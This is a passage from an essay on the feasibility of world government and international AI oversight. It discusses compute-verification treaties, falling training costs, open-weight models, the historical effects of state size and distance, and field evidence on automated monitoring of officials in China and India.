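Owners would have to declare their larger clusters of chips, and governments would report transfers. Inspectors would have continuing access to the declared sites and could demand to see suspicious ones. They would measure the chips' power use and network traffic, and repeat parts of a declared training run to check that the results matched. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose joint monitoring of every entrance chips could pass through, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile factories under the START treaty. They think this could be ready in under two years. They also want inspectors' cameras pointed at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters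 them.

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. As in Deudney's mutual restraint, there would be no world state above the two powers, but other countries would be under much more hierarchy than he wants.

AI could help the inspectors with all of this. It could compare a site's electricity use with its declared work, or search trade records for missing shipments. The best-tested use is finding data centres in satellite images. Joshua Clymer's classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Such a small sample is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work worldwide. But a false alarm does much less harm here than in predictive policing, because an inspector who finds an ordinary warehouse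 can leave, while police may detain someone they wrongly suspect.

AI might also read the code of training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking training on monitored clusters for new methods, which could reveal forbidden research done elsewhere. People who ran a small secret site would still want the big clusters for large-scale training, and that would give inspectors a chance to catch them.

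Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the known chips to remain manageable, since inspectors can cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. New chips come from so few factories that an authority could stop production if it had to. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, because a small site looks much like any other commercial building. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder, and researchers have studied it very little.

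### What cheaper training does to the count

The short list depends on dangerous AI requiring a large number of chips, and that number falls as developers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the requirement for language models had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

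Suppose that some dangerous capability now takes 10,000 H100s, working for a few months. The confidence interval makes a large difference to how soon a smaller group of chips could do the same work in the same time:

| Computing requirement halves every | Years until 100 chips are enough | Until 16 are enough | Until 1 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 7.8 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| 8 months | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
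| 5 months | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

At first the number of known sites grows more slowly than the requirement shrinks. By the 2023 estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are big enough for about 100 H100s, 20 to 30 times as many as are big enough for 10,000 H100s. At the middle rate, the authority's list would roughly double each year for four years. That is a heavy load for an international body but not an impossible one, since the American workplace-safety agency alone carried out more than 30,000 inspections in 2023.

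The search for undeclared sites grows much faster. A hundred H100s draw about as much electricity as a medium-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of such customers. Once 16 chips are enough, a group could stay below the draft treaty's limit and have nothing to declare. If one chip is enough, the authority would have to watch ordinary computers, and so in effect their owners. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. The authority would then face the scale limit again, along with many of the drawbacks of monitoring every person.

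The last column of the table is the least reliable. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, the decline may slow before it reaches a handful of chips. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The table also omits improvements in chips, which let the same computing power fit into a smaller building.

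### What published models do to the count

A developer can multiply the number of things to watch much faster by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run it. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025. Its training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s at half speed could perform in about 12 days, but a single H100 can run the finished model. An authority could have controlled the model before publication by watching one company, but afterwards it would have had to find every copy.

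Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that gap persists, an authority that noticed a dangerous capability in a closed model would have about that long to stop others from releasing an open model with the same capability. Inspectors could still prevent the release if open developers also needed large clusters and were subject to the same rules.

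Whether open models fall under the rules depends on the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, another open model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Both models exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. But Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals that limit training. One would ban only runs above 10²⁵, while the other two would ban only runs above 10²⁷ and require licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵. Neither model reached any of these levels. A higher threshold keeps the authority's list short partly by leaving out the models that are hardest to control later.

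Scher and colleagues propose to slow the fall in computing requirements by restricting the research that causes it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so the authority would still deal with a tiny part of humanity. But it would have to interview scientists and judge which ideas they may pursue, which is much harder to define than the number of chips in a building. If AI systems took over the research, the number of skilled people would no longer be a useful guide to how much research the authority had to monitor.

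The authority would have to act before anyone trained or released a dangerous model, because restricting research would not recall one already public. If it acted in time and research nearly stopped, its list might stay short for decades. If research continued at the middle rate, a capability that took 10,000 chips at the start would fall outside the 16-chip rule in about six years.

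## Does size still weaken law where communication is fast?

A world state with the ordinary duties of a government cannot avoid the scale limit by governing only a few things, so whether it could work depends on why large states have governed badly. If slow messages were the main reason, large states should have governed better once messages became fast, which happened long before AI. In 1775 a letter from London took a month or more to reach Boston, but after 1866 a telegram could cross the Atlantic in minutes.

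### Burke's ocean and the telegraph

In March 1775 Edmund Burke, a member of the British parliament, urged the House of Commons to conciliate the American colonies instead of subduing them. The last of his six reasons why the colonists were hard to govern was distance. "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution," he said, and the lack of a quick explanation on one point could defeat a whole system. He thought every large empire had this problem. The Ottoman sultan could not govern Egypt or Kurdistan as he governed Thrace, next to his capital, so he kept a loose rein there in order to govern at all. Montesquieu expected the ruler of a large empire to compensate for distance by using fear, while Burke's sultan did so by asking less of his distant provinces.

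Burke's other five reasons for the colonists' resistance would have applied even if messages had crossed the Atlantic instantly. The colonists were descended from English people who prized liberty, and they had their own assemblies. Dissenting Protestantism in the north, the pride of slave-owners in the south and a wide knowledge of law also made them quick to resist.

Duncan Bell's *Dissolving Distance* (2005) describes how British writers came to think that steam and the telegraph had removed the obstacle Burke saw in distance. In 1861 John Stuart Mill still held that countries half a globe apart could not share a government, or even a federation, because their peoples did not debate in the same arena. In 1883 the Cambridge historian J. R. Seeley wrote that steam had given the political body a new circulation and electricity a new nervous system. He hoped that Britain and its settler colonies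 would form one state. Supporters of the idea founded the Imperial Federation League in 1884, but could not agree on a plan and dissolved it nine years later. The colonies did not want more instructions from London, even though they could now receive them at once.

H. G. Wells went further in *Anticipations* (1901), a book of forecasts. He argued that faster transport and communication had made existing states too small. He expected the English-speaking peoples to federate and a world state with a common language and rule to follow eventually. Engineers and other technically trained people would run it with little regard for elections. Wells also expected them to let peoples he considered inefficient die out, so his world state would have been a despotism by Kant's standard and most others.

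The telegraph helped governments keep control. When Indian soldiers rebelled against the East India Company in May 1857, clerks in Delhi telegraphed a warning to the Punjab, and British officers at Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments before they could join in. Yet Britain gave up India in 1947, even though ministers in London could by then speak to Delhi by telephone.

### More states in a faster world

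The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has had 193 since 2011. In *The Size of Polities in Historical Political Economy*, Moriguchi and Sng (2022) trace the growth in the second half of the twentieth century to the collapse of the colonial empires and the Soviet Union. UN membership somewhat exaggerates the increase in the number of states, because Italy, Japan and Switzerland were already states in 1945 but joined later. Even so, the number of states rose steeply during the decades that brought jet travel, satellites and the internet.

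This counts against Wells but does not prove Kant right. The empires ran out of money, lost wars and lost the consent of their subjects, and few fell because a governor had not received his orders. Fast communication also helped their opponents. The telegraph reached Beijing in the 1880s, and rebellious provinces used it to announce their independence during the 1911 revolution.

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore offer a more general explanation in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). Some costs of government, such as those of an army or a legal code, rise little with population, so a large state can spread them over more taxpayers. But a large state contains more kinds of people, who must live under one policy. In the model, people live along a line and are worse off the farther they are from their government. Distance on this line represents both physical distance and disagreement.

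A made-up example shows how the two costs interact. Suppose that a government has a fixed cost of $10 billion a year, and that living under policies they would not have chosen costs citizens, on average, $1 a year for every million people in the state. With a population of P million, the total cost per head in dollars is

10,000/P + P

In a state of 50 million people, each person pays $200 towards the government and loses $50 through disagreement, for a total of $250. At 100 million, the total falls to its minimum of $200. At 200 million, it is back to $250, because disagreement adds more to the total than the larger state saves.

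| Population | Cost per head | If the fixed cost falls by three-quarters | If the cost of disagreement falls by three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | $425 | $125 | $406 |
| 50 million | $250 | $100 | $213 |
| 100 million | $200 | $125 | $125 |
| 200 million | $250 | $213 | $100 |
| 400 million | $425 | $406 | $125 |
| 8.3 billion | $8,301 | $8,300 | $2,076 |

Better technology therefore does not necessarily favour larger states. If AI made government cheaper to run, the best size in this example would fall from 100 million to 50 million people, because a small country could then afford a full set of institutions. If AI instead reduced disagreement by letting one government adapt its rules to each group, the best size would rise to 200 million. For a single state of 8.3 billion to be the best size, the harm from disagreement would have to fall by a factor of almost 7,000. The example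 understates the case for a world state, because it assumes that disagreement keeps growing with population, although the variety of human opinion must have some ceiling, and because it leaves out any danger that only a world authority could prevent.

People at the edge lose twice as much through disagreement as the average citizen does if the government sits in the middle of the line. In the state of 100 million, they bear a cost of $300 each and would prefer a state of about 71 million. Alesina and Spolaore therefore expect majority voting to produce too many small states, and dictators to hold larger ones together because they can ignore the people at the edge.

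They also expect more states when trade is free, because a small country that can sell abroad does not need a large home market. Cheap transport and communication have made both governing and trading easier, so the inventions that helped central governments rule distant provinces also made it easier for those provinces to manage on their own.

The model has gaps. Moriguchi and Sng point out that it predicts states of equal size, whereas China has about 130,000 times as many people as Tuvalu. They also think that small states multiplied in the 1990s partly because the United States widened the area in which it kept order. In the 1930s, when Britain and France were weak and the United States stood aside, Austria and Czechoslovakia lost their independence to Germany. If Moriguchi and Sng are right, many small states owe their survival to a dominant power, and the rise in their number is not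 evidence that the world can do without one.

### Distance and taxes in Qing China

China before the telegraph is the best place to look for the effect Montesquieu and Burke described. Sng (2014) argues in *Size and dynastic decline* that the empire's size created a severe principal-agent problem under the Qing dynasty between 1700 and 1850. The emperor could not watch distant officials, so they could extort money from taxpayers at little risk. People would have revolted if he had added heavy taxes of his own, so he taxed lightly and could not pay for much government. Economic growth could make the problem worse by giving officials more to steal.

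In an earlier draft, Sng (2011) shows how slowly news travelled. When rebels captured Wuchang, about 1,000 kilometres from Beijing, in 1853, the news took eight days to reach the court. A highest-priority official report took ten days between Beijing and Shanghai.

Sng compared land tax per head and the density of counties, the lowest tier of formal administration, across regions. Both were significantly higher near Beijing than far away, even after he allowed for other regional differences. He also reconstructed the dynasty's revenue from 1650 to 1850. It peaked early in the eighteenth century and then declined, although the population grew from under 150 million to more than 400 million over the two centuries.

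The resulting government was very small for its population. Moriguchi and Sng estimate that in 1800 China had about 20,000 ranked officials for perhaps 300 million people, or one for every 15,000. England had one royal official for every 4,000 people in the sixteenth century. In 1750 the Chinese state collected about 11 per cent as much tax per head, measured in silver, as the English state. The comparison of officials is loose, because Chinese magistrates also employed many clerks and runners without rank. But an earlier episode also suggests that a larger state had a thinner administration. In the middle of the sixth century, three rival regimes had about 2,300 counties between them. A few decades later, after the Sui dynasty had reunited the country, there were 1,255.

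Chinese subjects could petition the emperor directly about corrupt officials, and the Qianlong and Jiaqing emperors encouraged them to do so on taking the throne. Each soon reversed his policy because he could not handle the flood of complaints or find out which were true. Japan borrowed the system in the eighteenth century, and it worked fairly well there. Petitions exposed corrupt officials and led to fire brigades and a hospital for the poor in Edo, now Tokyo. Faster post would not have solved the Chinese emperors' problem, because the petitions were already reaching them. They lacked the capacity to process the petitions, which AI could supply, and a way to check accusations from places they had never seen, which is harder to provide.

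Sng and Moriguchi compared the two countries more fully in *Asia's Little Divergence* (2014). Japan's government under the Tokugawa shoguns taxed more per head than the Qing and supplied more coins, roads and famine relief. Its revenue grew with its population, while China's revenue shrank after 1750. But Japan was also much less centralised. More than 260 lords ran their own domains almost independently under the shogun, so the two countries differed in how they were governed as well as in size.

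Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong argue instead that China taxed lightly because it had a fairly peaceful frontier and little need for money. Moriguchi and Sng reply that attempts to collect more in an emergency could threaten the regime, citing the Ming dynasty, whose taxes for war against the Manchus set off the rebellions that destroyed it. An absolute ruler also has trouble making promises that his tax collectors will believe. If no law prevents him from confiscating what they earn, they have reason to hide it, and he may find it cheaper to pay them badly and let them keep some of what they collect. Better surveillance would make this arrangement unnecessary only if the collectors could trust him not to confiscate their earnings once he could see them.

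Faster messages did not end complaints about distance in China. The 2011 draft cites Mao's remark to Richard Nixon in 1972 that he had changed only a few places near Beijing. He was being modest, since his Great Leap Forward had starved people in Sichuan, some 1,500 kilometres away. His orders reached the province, but reliable news of the harvests did not come back in time.

### Territory and the rule of law in former colonies

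Olsson and Hansson (2011), in *Country size and the rule of law*, report that size still weakens the rule of law, which suggests that slow communication does not explain the whole effect. The figures here come from the 2007 version of their paper, which Hansson reprinted in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Social Distance, Institutions, and Economic Growth*.

Olsson and Hansson treat law as something that weakens as it spreads outwards from the capital. In their model the average strength of law in a country is

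z × (1 − a(1 + q)s/4)

where z is the strength of law in the capital, s is the size of the country, a is the rate at which law weakens with distance, and q runs from 0 for a capital in the middle to 1 for a capital on the border. If a times s is 0.8, a country with a central capital has on average 80 per cent of the capital's strength of law, and one with its capital on the border has 60 per cent. Halving a raises these figures to 90 and 80 per cent.

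Faster communication could lower *a*, but Olsson and Hansson suggest that *a* also covers the possibility that people far from the capital want different laws, or that a neighbouring government competes for their obedience. They give the eastern Congo as an example. They also think size harms law because large countries depend less on trade and tend to have more oil and minerals, so their rulers have less need of courts that foreign merchants can rely on.

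To test this, they used data on 127 former colonies. Colonial powers had drawn the borders, often with little knowledge of the land, so a government's quality is unlikely to have determined how much territory it had. Olsson and Hansson measured the rule of law with the World Bank's 2004 index, which combines many assessments of courts, police, contracts and crime. Its highest and lowest scores are 4.23 points apart. They allowed for distance from the equator and location in sub-Saharan Africa, and adjusted separately for Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

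The coefficient on the logarithm of area was −0.152, with a standard error of 0.016. By this estimate, a country of one million square kilometres would score 1.05 points below one of 1,000 square kilometres, a quarter of the whole range. Doubling a country's area would lower its score by about 0.11. (The paper gives 0.152 for a doubling, but with natural logarithms that is the effect of multiplying the area by about 2.7.)

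The result survived many checks:

| What Olsson and Hansson changed | Coefficient on area | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | −0.152 | 127 |
| Added population | −0.132 | 127 |
| Added ethnic division | −0.158 | 92 |
| Added an index of how centralised the state is | −0.140 | 88 |
| Added openness to trade and energy rents | −0.107 | 80 |
| Left out countries with under a million people | −0.162 | 90 |
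| Replaced the rule of law with government effectiveness | −0.081 | not given here |

Population had no clear effect once area was in the equation, and federal countries did no better than centralised ones. Area had only about half as much effect on the competence of the bureaucracy and the quality of public services (last row) as on the rule of law, which is relevant to Rousseau's complaint about officials.

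The evidence that a capital's location matters is weaker. Countries whose capital lay far from the centre had weaker law, but that distance tends to be longer in big countries. When Olsson and Hansson measured the distance relative to the country's size, and controlled for area and for whether the capital was on the coast, they could no longer distinguish its effect from chance.

A larger weakness is that the study covers a single year. Every government in it had telephones by 2004, so slow messages between officials cannot directly explain the pattern. But courts in a distant province might be weak because the province once took weeks to reach, and one year of data is not enough to tell whether the effect has been fading. China and Russia are missing because no western European power colonised them. The separate adjustment for Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States adds almost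 two points to their expected scores. Three of the four are among the world's largest countries and have strong legal systems, so good institutions can evidently outweigh size.

Overseas dependencies raise a further doubt, because places that still belonged to another country scored 0.58 points higher than independent ones of the same size. The study treats Martinique as a tiny territory close to its own centre, although it is part of France and nearly 7,000 kilometres from Paris. Wealthy democracies governed many of these places, and the inhabitants ran much of their own administration, so the comparison is hardly fair to independent states. Even so, law from across an ocean was stronger than Burke would have expected.

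Extending the estimate to a world state implies a surprisingly small drop. The land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres, and a state that size would score about 0.75 points below a country of one million square kilometres. The effect depends on proportional differences in area, so going from a large country to the whole world lowers the score less than going from a small island to a large country. However, no state that size has ever existed, and a world state would have no foreign trade to discipline its rulers.

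### Capitals that few people watch

Filipe Campante and Quoc-Anh Do's *Isolated Capital Cities, Accountability, and Corruption* (2014) compares American states by how far people live from the state capital. The states had good roads, telephones and one national legal system, but those with isolated capitals had more corruption, measured mainly by federal convictions of public officials. Newspapers covered state politics less when their readers lived far from the capital, and people far away knew less about state government and voted less in state elections.

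Convictions are an imperfect measure because they depend on how hard prosecutors look. Fifty states are also a small sample. Most capitals are where they are for historical reasons, so states with remote capitals may differ in other ways. Campante and Do address this last problem by using the location of a state's geographical centre to predict how isolated its capital would be.

In their explanation, people in the provinces do not watch their rulers, whereas Montesquieu worried that the ruler could not see the provinces. Madison, who had defended the large republic in 1787, conceded four years later that a larger country makes each individual "more insignificant" in his own eyes. AI that helps officials in the capital monitor the provinces does not address this problem, and AI that helps citizens follow what those officials do would help only the citizens who want to know.

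### Populous countries and divided power

Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger (2018), in *A general theory of power concentration*, found that authority is less concentrated in countries with more people, which more directly challenges Montesquieu's claim that large states need a despot. They used many measures and covered most sovereign states back to the nineteenth century. They explain the pattern by trust and by heterogeneity, since a larger population contains more groups with different wishes. They suggest that it may be a general law of politics. Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Concentration*, a chapter of their book *Population and Politics*, apply the argument to the division of power within the central government and between the centre and the regions.

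India, the United States and Brazil fit the pattern, since all three are federations with strong legislatures. China fits it less well. Its local governments do most of the country's public spending, but the Communist Party appoints the people who run them and can dismiss them. China would therefore look decentralised if judged by who spends the money rather than by who can overrule whom.

Divided authority is also distinct from effective law. Nigeria is a populous federation with weak courts, while Singapore has strong courts under a party that has governed since 1959. Gerring and colleagues measure size by population, whereas Olsson and Hansson found that territory mattered and population did not. Both findings can be true, because a large country may divide power among many bodies and still fail, like Burke's sultan, to enforce its laws in remote districts.

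Gerring and colleagues' finding weakens the case that size leads to despotism, but it is reassuring about a world state only if the causes of divided power would persist under AI administration. If populous countries share power because their many groups insist on it, better administration will not stop those groups from insisting. If they share it because the centre cannot manage everything, as Burke thought, then AI that lets the centre manage more could make sharing unnecessary. Gerring and colleagues favour the first explanation. But every country in their data had human officials, and none could have governed a large population without delegating a great deal to them.

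### Which causes the evidence can separate

None of these studies fully separates slow communication from the other disadvantages of size. David Stasavage comes closest, but only for representative assemblies. Moriguchi and Sng report his finding that assemblies in the larger states of preindustrial Europe met less regularly because travel and communication were expensive, a cost that video calls have removed.

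Sng's evidence reflects both slow communication and officials' incentives to steal. Distant districts were also less like the places the court knew, so it was harder to tell whether a tax shortfall there came from corruption or a bad harvest. With a telegraph, the emperor would have learned sooner that revenue was low, but not why. Automated monitoring could do more to distinguish these causes if it recorded harvests as well as tax payments.

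Olsson and Hansson separate the causes better. Ethnic and religious divisions do not account for the effect of territorial size in their data, though measures of these divisions are weak evidence of whether people in different regions want different policies. Trade and energy rents account for at most some of the effect. Adding both to the equation reduces the coefficient by about 30 per cent, but part of that fall may come from losing 47 countries from the sample. The remaining effect could reflect unsupervised officials, armed groups in the hinterland, unfunded courts or the after-effects of colonial rule. AI might improve the supervision of officials, but it would not by itself fund courts or disarm militias. Income from AI could also do the harm that Olsson and Hansson expect from oil and mines.

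Most of this research also measures only the costs of size. Moriguchi and Sng note that there is little empirical work on the benefits, an obvious one being peace. Before China's first unification in 221 BCE, Confucians, Daoists and their rivals all blamed the wars of their time on the division of the country and wanted a single ruler to end them. An index of courts and contracts inside each country doesn't measure the lawlessness between countries that made Kant want some kind of union.

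A better test of communication would track provinces before and after they got a telegraph line or mobile network, and compare them with provinces that got one later. If tax revenue rose and extortion fell soon after the connection, slow messages were a large part of the problem. If nothing changed until the government also sent auditors, the problem was the local officials.

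## Do automated systems make officials carry out central orders?

A central government relies on officials to carry out its orders and report back, and each of them may drop, delay or alter what he receives. Rousseau saw this principal-agent problem in his distant clerks, and it recurs at every layer of officials. Suppose an order passes through five layers, and each carries out 90 per cent of what reaches it. After two layers 81 per cent of the order is left, and after five only 59 per cent. If reports lose as much on the way back up, those that reach the centre cover about 35 per cent of what it ordered.

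A world state would need only a few more layers of officials than a country. If each official directs ten others, and each one at the bottom serves 1,000 people, five layers below the top official can serve 100 million people and seven can serve 10 billion.

| Share that each layer carries out | What is left after 5 layers (100 million people) | After 7 layers (10 billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 33 per cent | 21 per cent |
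| 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 93 per cent |

On these figures, a world state whose layers each carried out 95 per cent of their orders would do better than a country whose layers each carried out 90 per cent. Automation could also shorten the chain of command. If software let each official direct 100 others, four layers would be enough for the whole world.

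Officials usually have reasons for what they leave out, though the arithmetic treats these losses as random. Automation therefore has to deal with people who will look for ways around it. It may let a sensor report directly to the capital, pay citizens without passing the money through officials, or take over the officials' decisions. Researchers have tested the first two in the field, mostly with technology much simpler than modern AI.

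### Pollution monitors in China

Since 2005 the careers of Chinese city leaders have depended partly on meeting environmental targets. For years their own local bureaus collected the air-quality readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A city could leave out its dirtiest days or report lower pollution figures.

Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected the monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to the capital in real time and published them every hour. The system raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. The instruments that measured PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same, so a sudden change in the readings would have to come from how officials reported them.

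*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings just before and after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, against an average of 99.5 afterwards, so the old reports had left out about a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements showed no jump on those dates. Of the 74 cities where the researchers could estimate the effect separately, 33 had clearly under-reported, and those that under-reported most tended to be poorer and more polluted. People also searched online for face masks and air filters much more after the switch, although a public information campaign at the same time may explain part of the increase.

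This is some of the best evidence that automation can restore a broken link between officials and the central government. However, it fixed only the reporting, and the central government wanted cleaner air. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that local governments concentrated their efforts around the automated stations, where pollution fell by 3.2 per cent compared with areas farther away. Water monitors had a similar effect. According to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, officials had an incentive to be strict with factories just upstream of a station and lax with those downstream, because a river station detects only pollution from upstream.

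Some officials interfered with the air monitors. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose. In 2016 the central government responded by hiring six private firms to take over nearly 1,500 stations. It assigned each firm cities scattered across several provinces, partly to keep the firms from growing close to local officials.

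Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, argue that many cities then bought influence over the firms running their monitors. The probability that a city gave its monitoring firm other public contracts rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution while satellites showed no change, and officials took fewer enforcement actions for air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and his co-authors estimate roughly that the contracts undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's gains in these cities, and at the upper end of that range the reform would have made the reporting worse.

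The economist Lin Yang (2026), who discussed *Strategic Capture of Monitors* at a conference, doubts that the evidence is conclusive. The satellite data have a resolution of about 10 kilometres, so if a city moved polluting businesses a few kilometres away from its monitors, the stations would accurately record cleaner air and the satellites would not detect the move. A city might also hire the firm that already maintains its national stations for convenience. Even if the contracts were bribes, cities now had to pay for manipulation that used to be free.

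Her last point seems right to me about the whole episode, since each reform made cheating harder without ending it. Cities and monitoring firms colluded in at least one case. In Linfen in 2018, people blocked the air inlets, pointed electric fans at the sampling ports and restarted equipment at night, which lowered the readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, including staff of the private operator, and a court sent the former director of the local environmental bureau to prison for two years.

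There is evidence of this outside China too. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found groups of them in 14 metropolitan areas that showed signs of being shut down strategically to avoid recording high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

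China's reform began partly because the US embassy in Beijing, outside the chain of officials, was also measuring the air. From 2008 it published hourly readings that were typically worse than the official figures, and the public began to doubt the government. Greenstone and his co-authors later checked the official reports against data from American satellites. A world state would have no foreign embassies to provide an independent check. It could launch satellites, but the centre would still have to trust the readings of the officials who controlled them.

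### Complaints that never reach the province

A government can also learn about its officials from the people they govern. Petitions overwhelmed the Qing emperors in the eighteenth century, but software can now sort far more complaints than their clerks could read. However, the most useful complaints may never reach the central government if the officials who collect them are the ones people are complaining about.

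*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) uses leaked emails from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, the tier of government between a county and a province, to compare what local officials knew with what they passed on. The department monitored online complaints and wrote reports on the ones that had caused public anger. Some reports went to the province and others stayed in the prefecture. Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 separate complaints and sent 590 of them to the province.

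| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| The prefecture itself | 78 | 17 (22 per cent) |
| Counties where prefecture leaders were born or had worked | 187 | 71 (38 per cent) |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 (50 per cent) |

(The paper's text gives 31 per cent for the prefecture, but 17 out of 78 is 22 per cent.) The pattern remained after Pan and Chen allowed for how common and serious the complaints were and whether the province could have heard about them in other ways. Complaints affecting groups of people were also much less likely to be passed up than complaints from single households.

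The department did this mainly by leaving things out, and it rarely needed to falsify anything. A report could mislead even if every statement in it was true, which makes such concealment hard to punish. Faster communication between the prefecture and the province would not have helped, since emails already arrived instantly.

Pan and Chen had data from only one prefecture, but they checked 54 others and found that local leaders in 45 had similar reasons to seek promotion. Provincial leaders may also have learned more from telephone calls or other departments. Pan and Chen could not prove that the emails were genuine, though they thought the archive's size and complexity made forgery very unlikely.

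Chinese officials seem to fear being reported to their superiors. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third of the counties that received an ordinary request replied. Counties were more responsive when the writer threatened to tell higher levels of government or to organise collective action.

AI could help a good deal here, because most of the complaints that the prefecture concealed stayed online, on websites it could not censor, and the province could have had a language model read them directly. But provincial leaders would still have to want the information. Pan and Chen point out that a superior who lacks the resources to supervise his subordinates may prefer to stay ignorant, because he can then plead innocence if a scandal breaks. None of the prefecture's leaders, including those whom citizens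 had accused, had been caught up in Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign by the end of 2016. Software that reads every complaint weakens the excuse of ignorance only if somebody above the province can see that it was running.

### Payments and identity checks in India

Automation can also take an official out of a transaction. India's rural employment scheme guarantees each household 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials have long stolen part of the wages, some by recording work that nobody did.

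Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, tested a remedy, biometric "Smartcards", with the government of Andhra Pradesh. The cards let bank staff in the villages confirm a person's identity by fingerprint before paying out cash. The researchers randomly chose the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, received the system. They then compared what the government spent with what households said they had been paid.

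Household earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent, while government spending on it did not change. The share of money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 per cent. Workers received their wages six to ten days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Reduced theft saved about $38.5 million a year, over nine times what the system cost to run. These gains came even though only about half of payments had moved to the new system after two years.

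The fingerprint checks were probably only part of the cause. The reform also brought in new organisations to manage the money and moved payment closer to the village. In villages that made the change, wages came faster even for people without a Smartcard, but theft fell only among those who had one. This suggests that the reorganisation sped up payments and the fingerprint checks reduced theft, though the evidence is weaker than for the main result because individuals did not receive cards at random.

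The same economists found a much worse outcome in the state of Jharkhand, where the government made biometric identification a condition of receiving subsidised food. Corruption fell there too, but *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that between 1.5 and 2 million people with a legitimate claim lost their benefits at some point during the reforms. The state had also been cancelling the ration cards of supposed "ghost" beneficiaries. A survey reported by The Wire found that close to 88 per cent of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households.

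Critics thought even this account was too favourable to the policy. Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, called the economists' summary of their findings misleading and described the result as pain without gain. The dispute is partly about how much weight to give a short period when the government tried to recover missing grain by reconciling its records.

The two programmes used similar technology for different purposes. Andhra Pradesh used it to deliver payments, and kept paying people who had no card. Jharkhand used it to decide who could collect food, so a person whose fingerprint failed to scan might receive none. After a decade of such research, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend offline alternatives for people the system fails to recognise, and advise governments to prioritise beneficiaries' experience over saving money.

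If success means carrying out orders, Jharkhand did well, since dealers could no longer easily ignore the identification rule. But the chain example counts every departure from an order as a loss, and some departures protect people, as when a shopkeeper gives rice to a widow he has known for years although her papers are out of date.

### The corruption detector that officials turned off

In the Indian trial, officials who lost money from the reform could not stop it. In China, however, some local governments shut down "Zero Trust", a system that compared large government databases to look for signs of corruption in officials' work and personal lives. Stephen Chen wrote in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (South China Morning Post, 2019) that the system had helped to catch 8,721 officials although only 30 counties and cities used it. He attributed the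 shutdowns partly to resistance from officials it could expose.

That explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on one news report. Local governments may have had better reasons for turning the system off. According to Futurism's *Did it work too well*, one researcher who had worked on the system admitted that it was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions and that a human had to work closely with it. The figure of 8,721 also does not show how many honest officials the system flagged.

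Central leaders have since pushed the technology much harder. Xi called for more tools against corruption in January 2025, and *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes how the campaign adopted AI tools such as DeepSeek. In January 2026 the party's discipline commission endorsed wider use of digital supervision (Yang Zekun, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*). The National Development and Reform Commission and seven other agencies then issued new guidelines on public tenders, under which AI is to flag suspicious documents, monitor the committees that review bids and make recommendations to the officials in charge (StratNews Global, *Xi Pushes AI to Root Out Bidding Corruption*).

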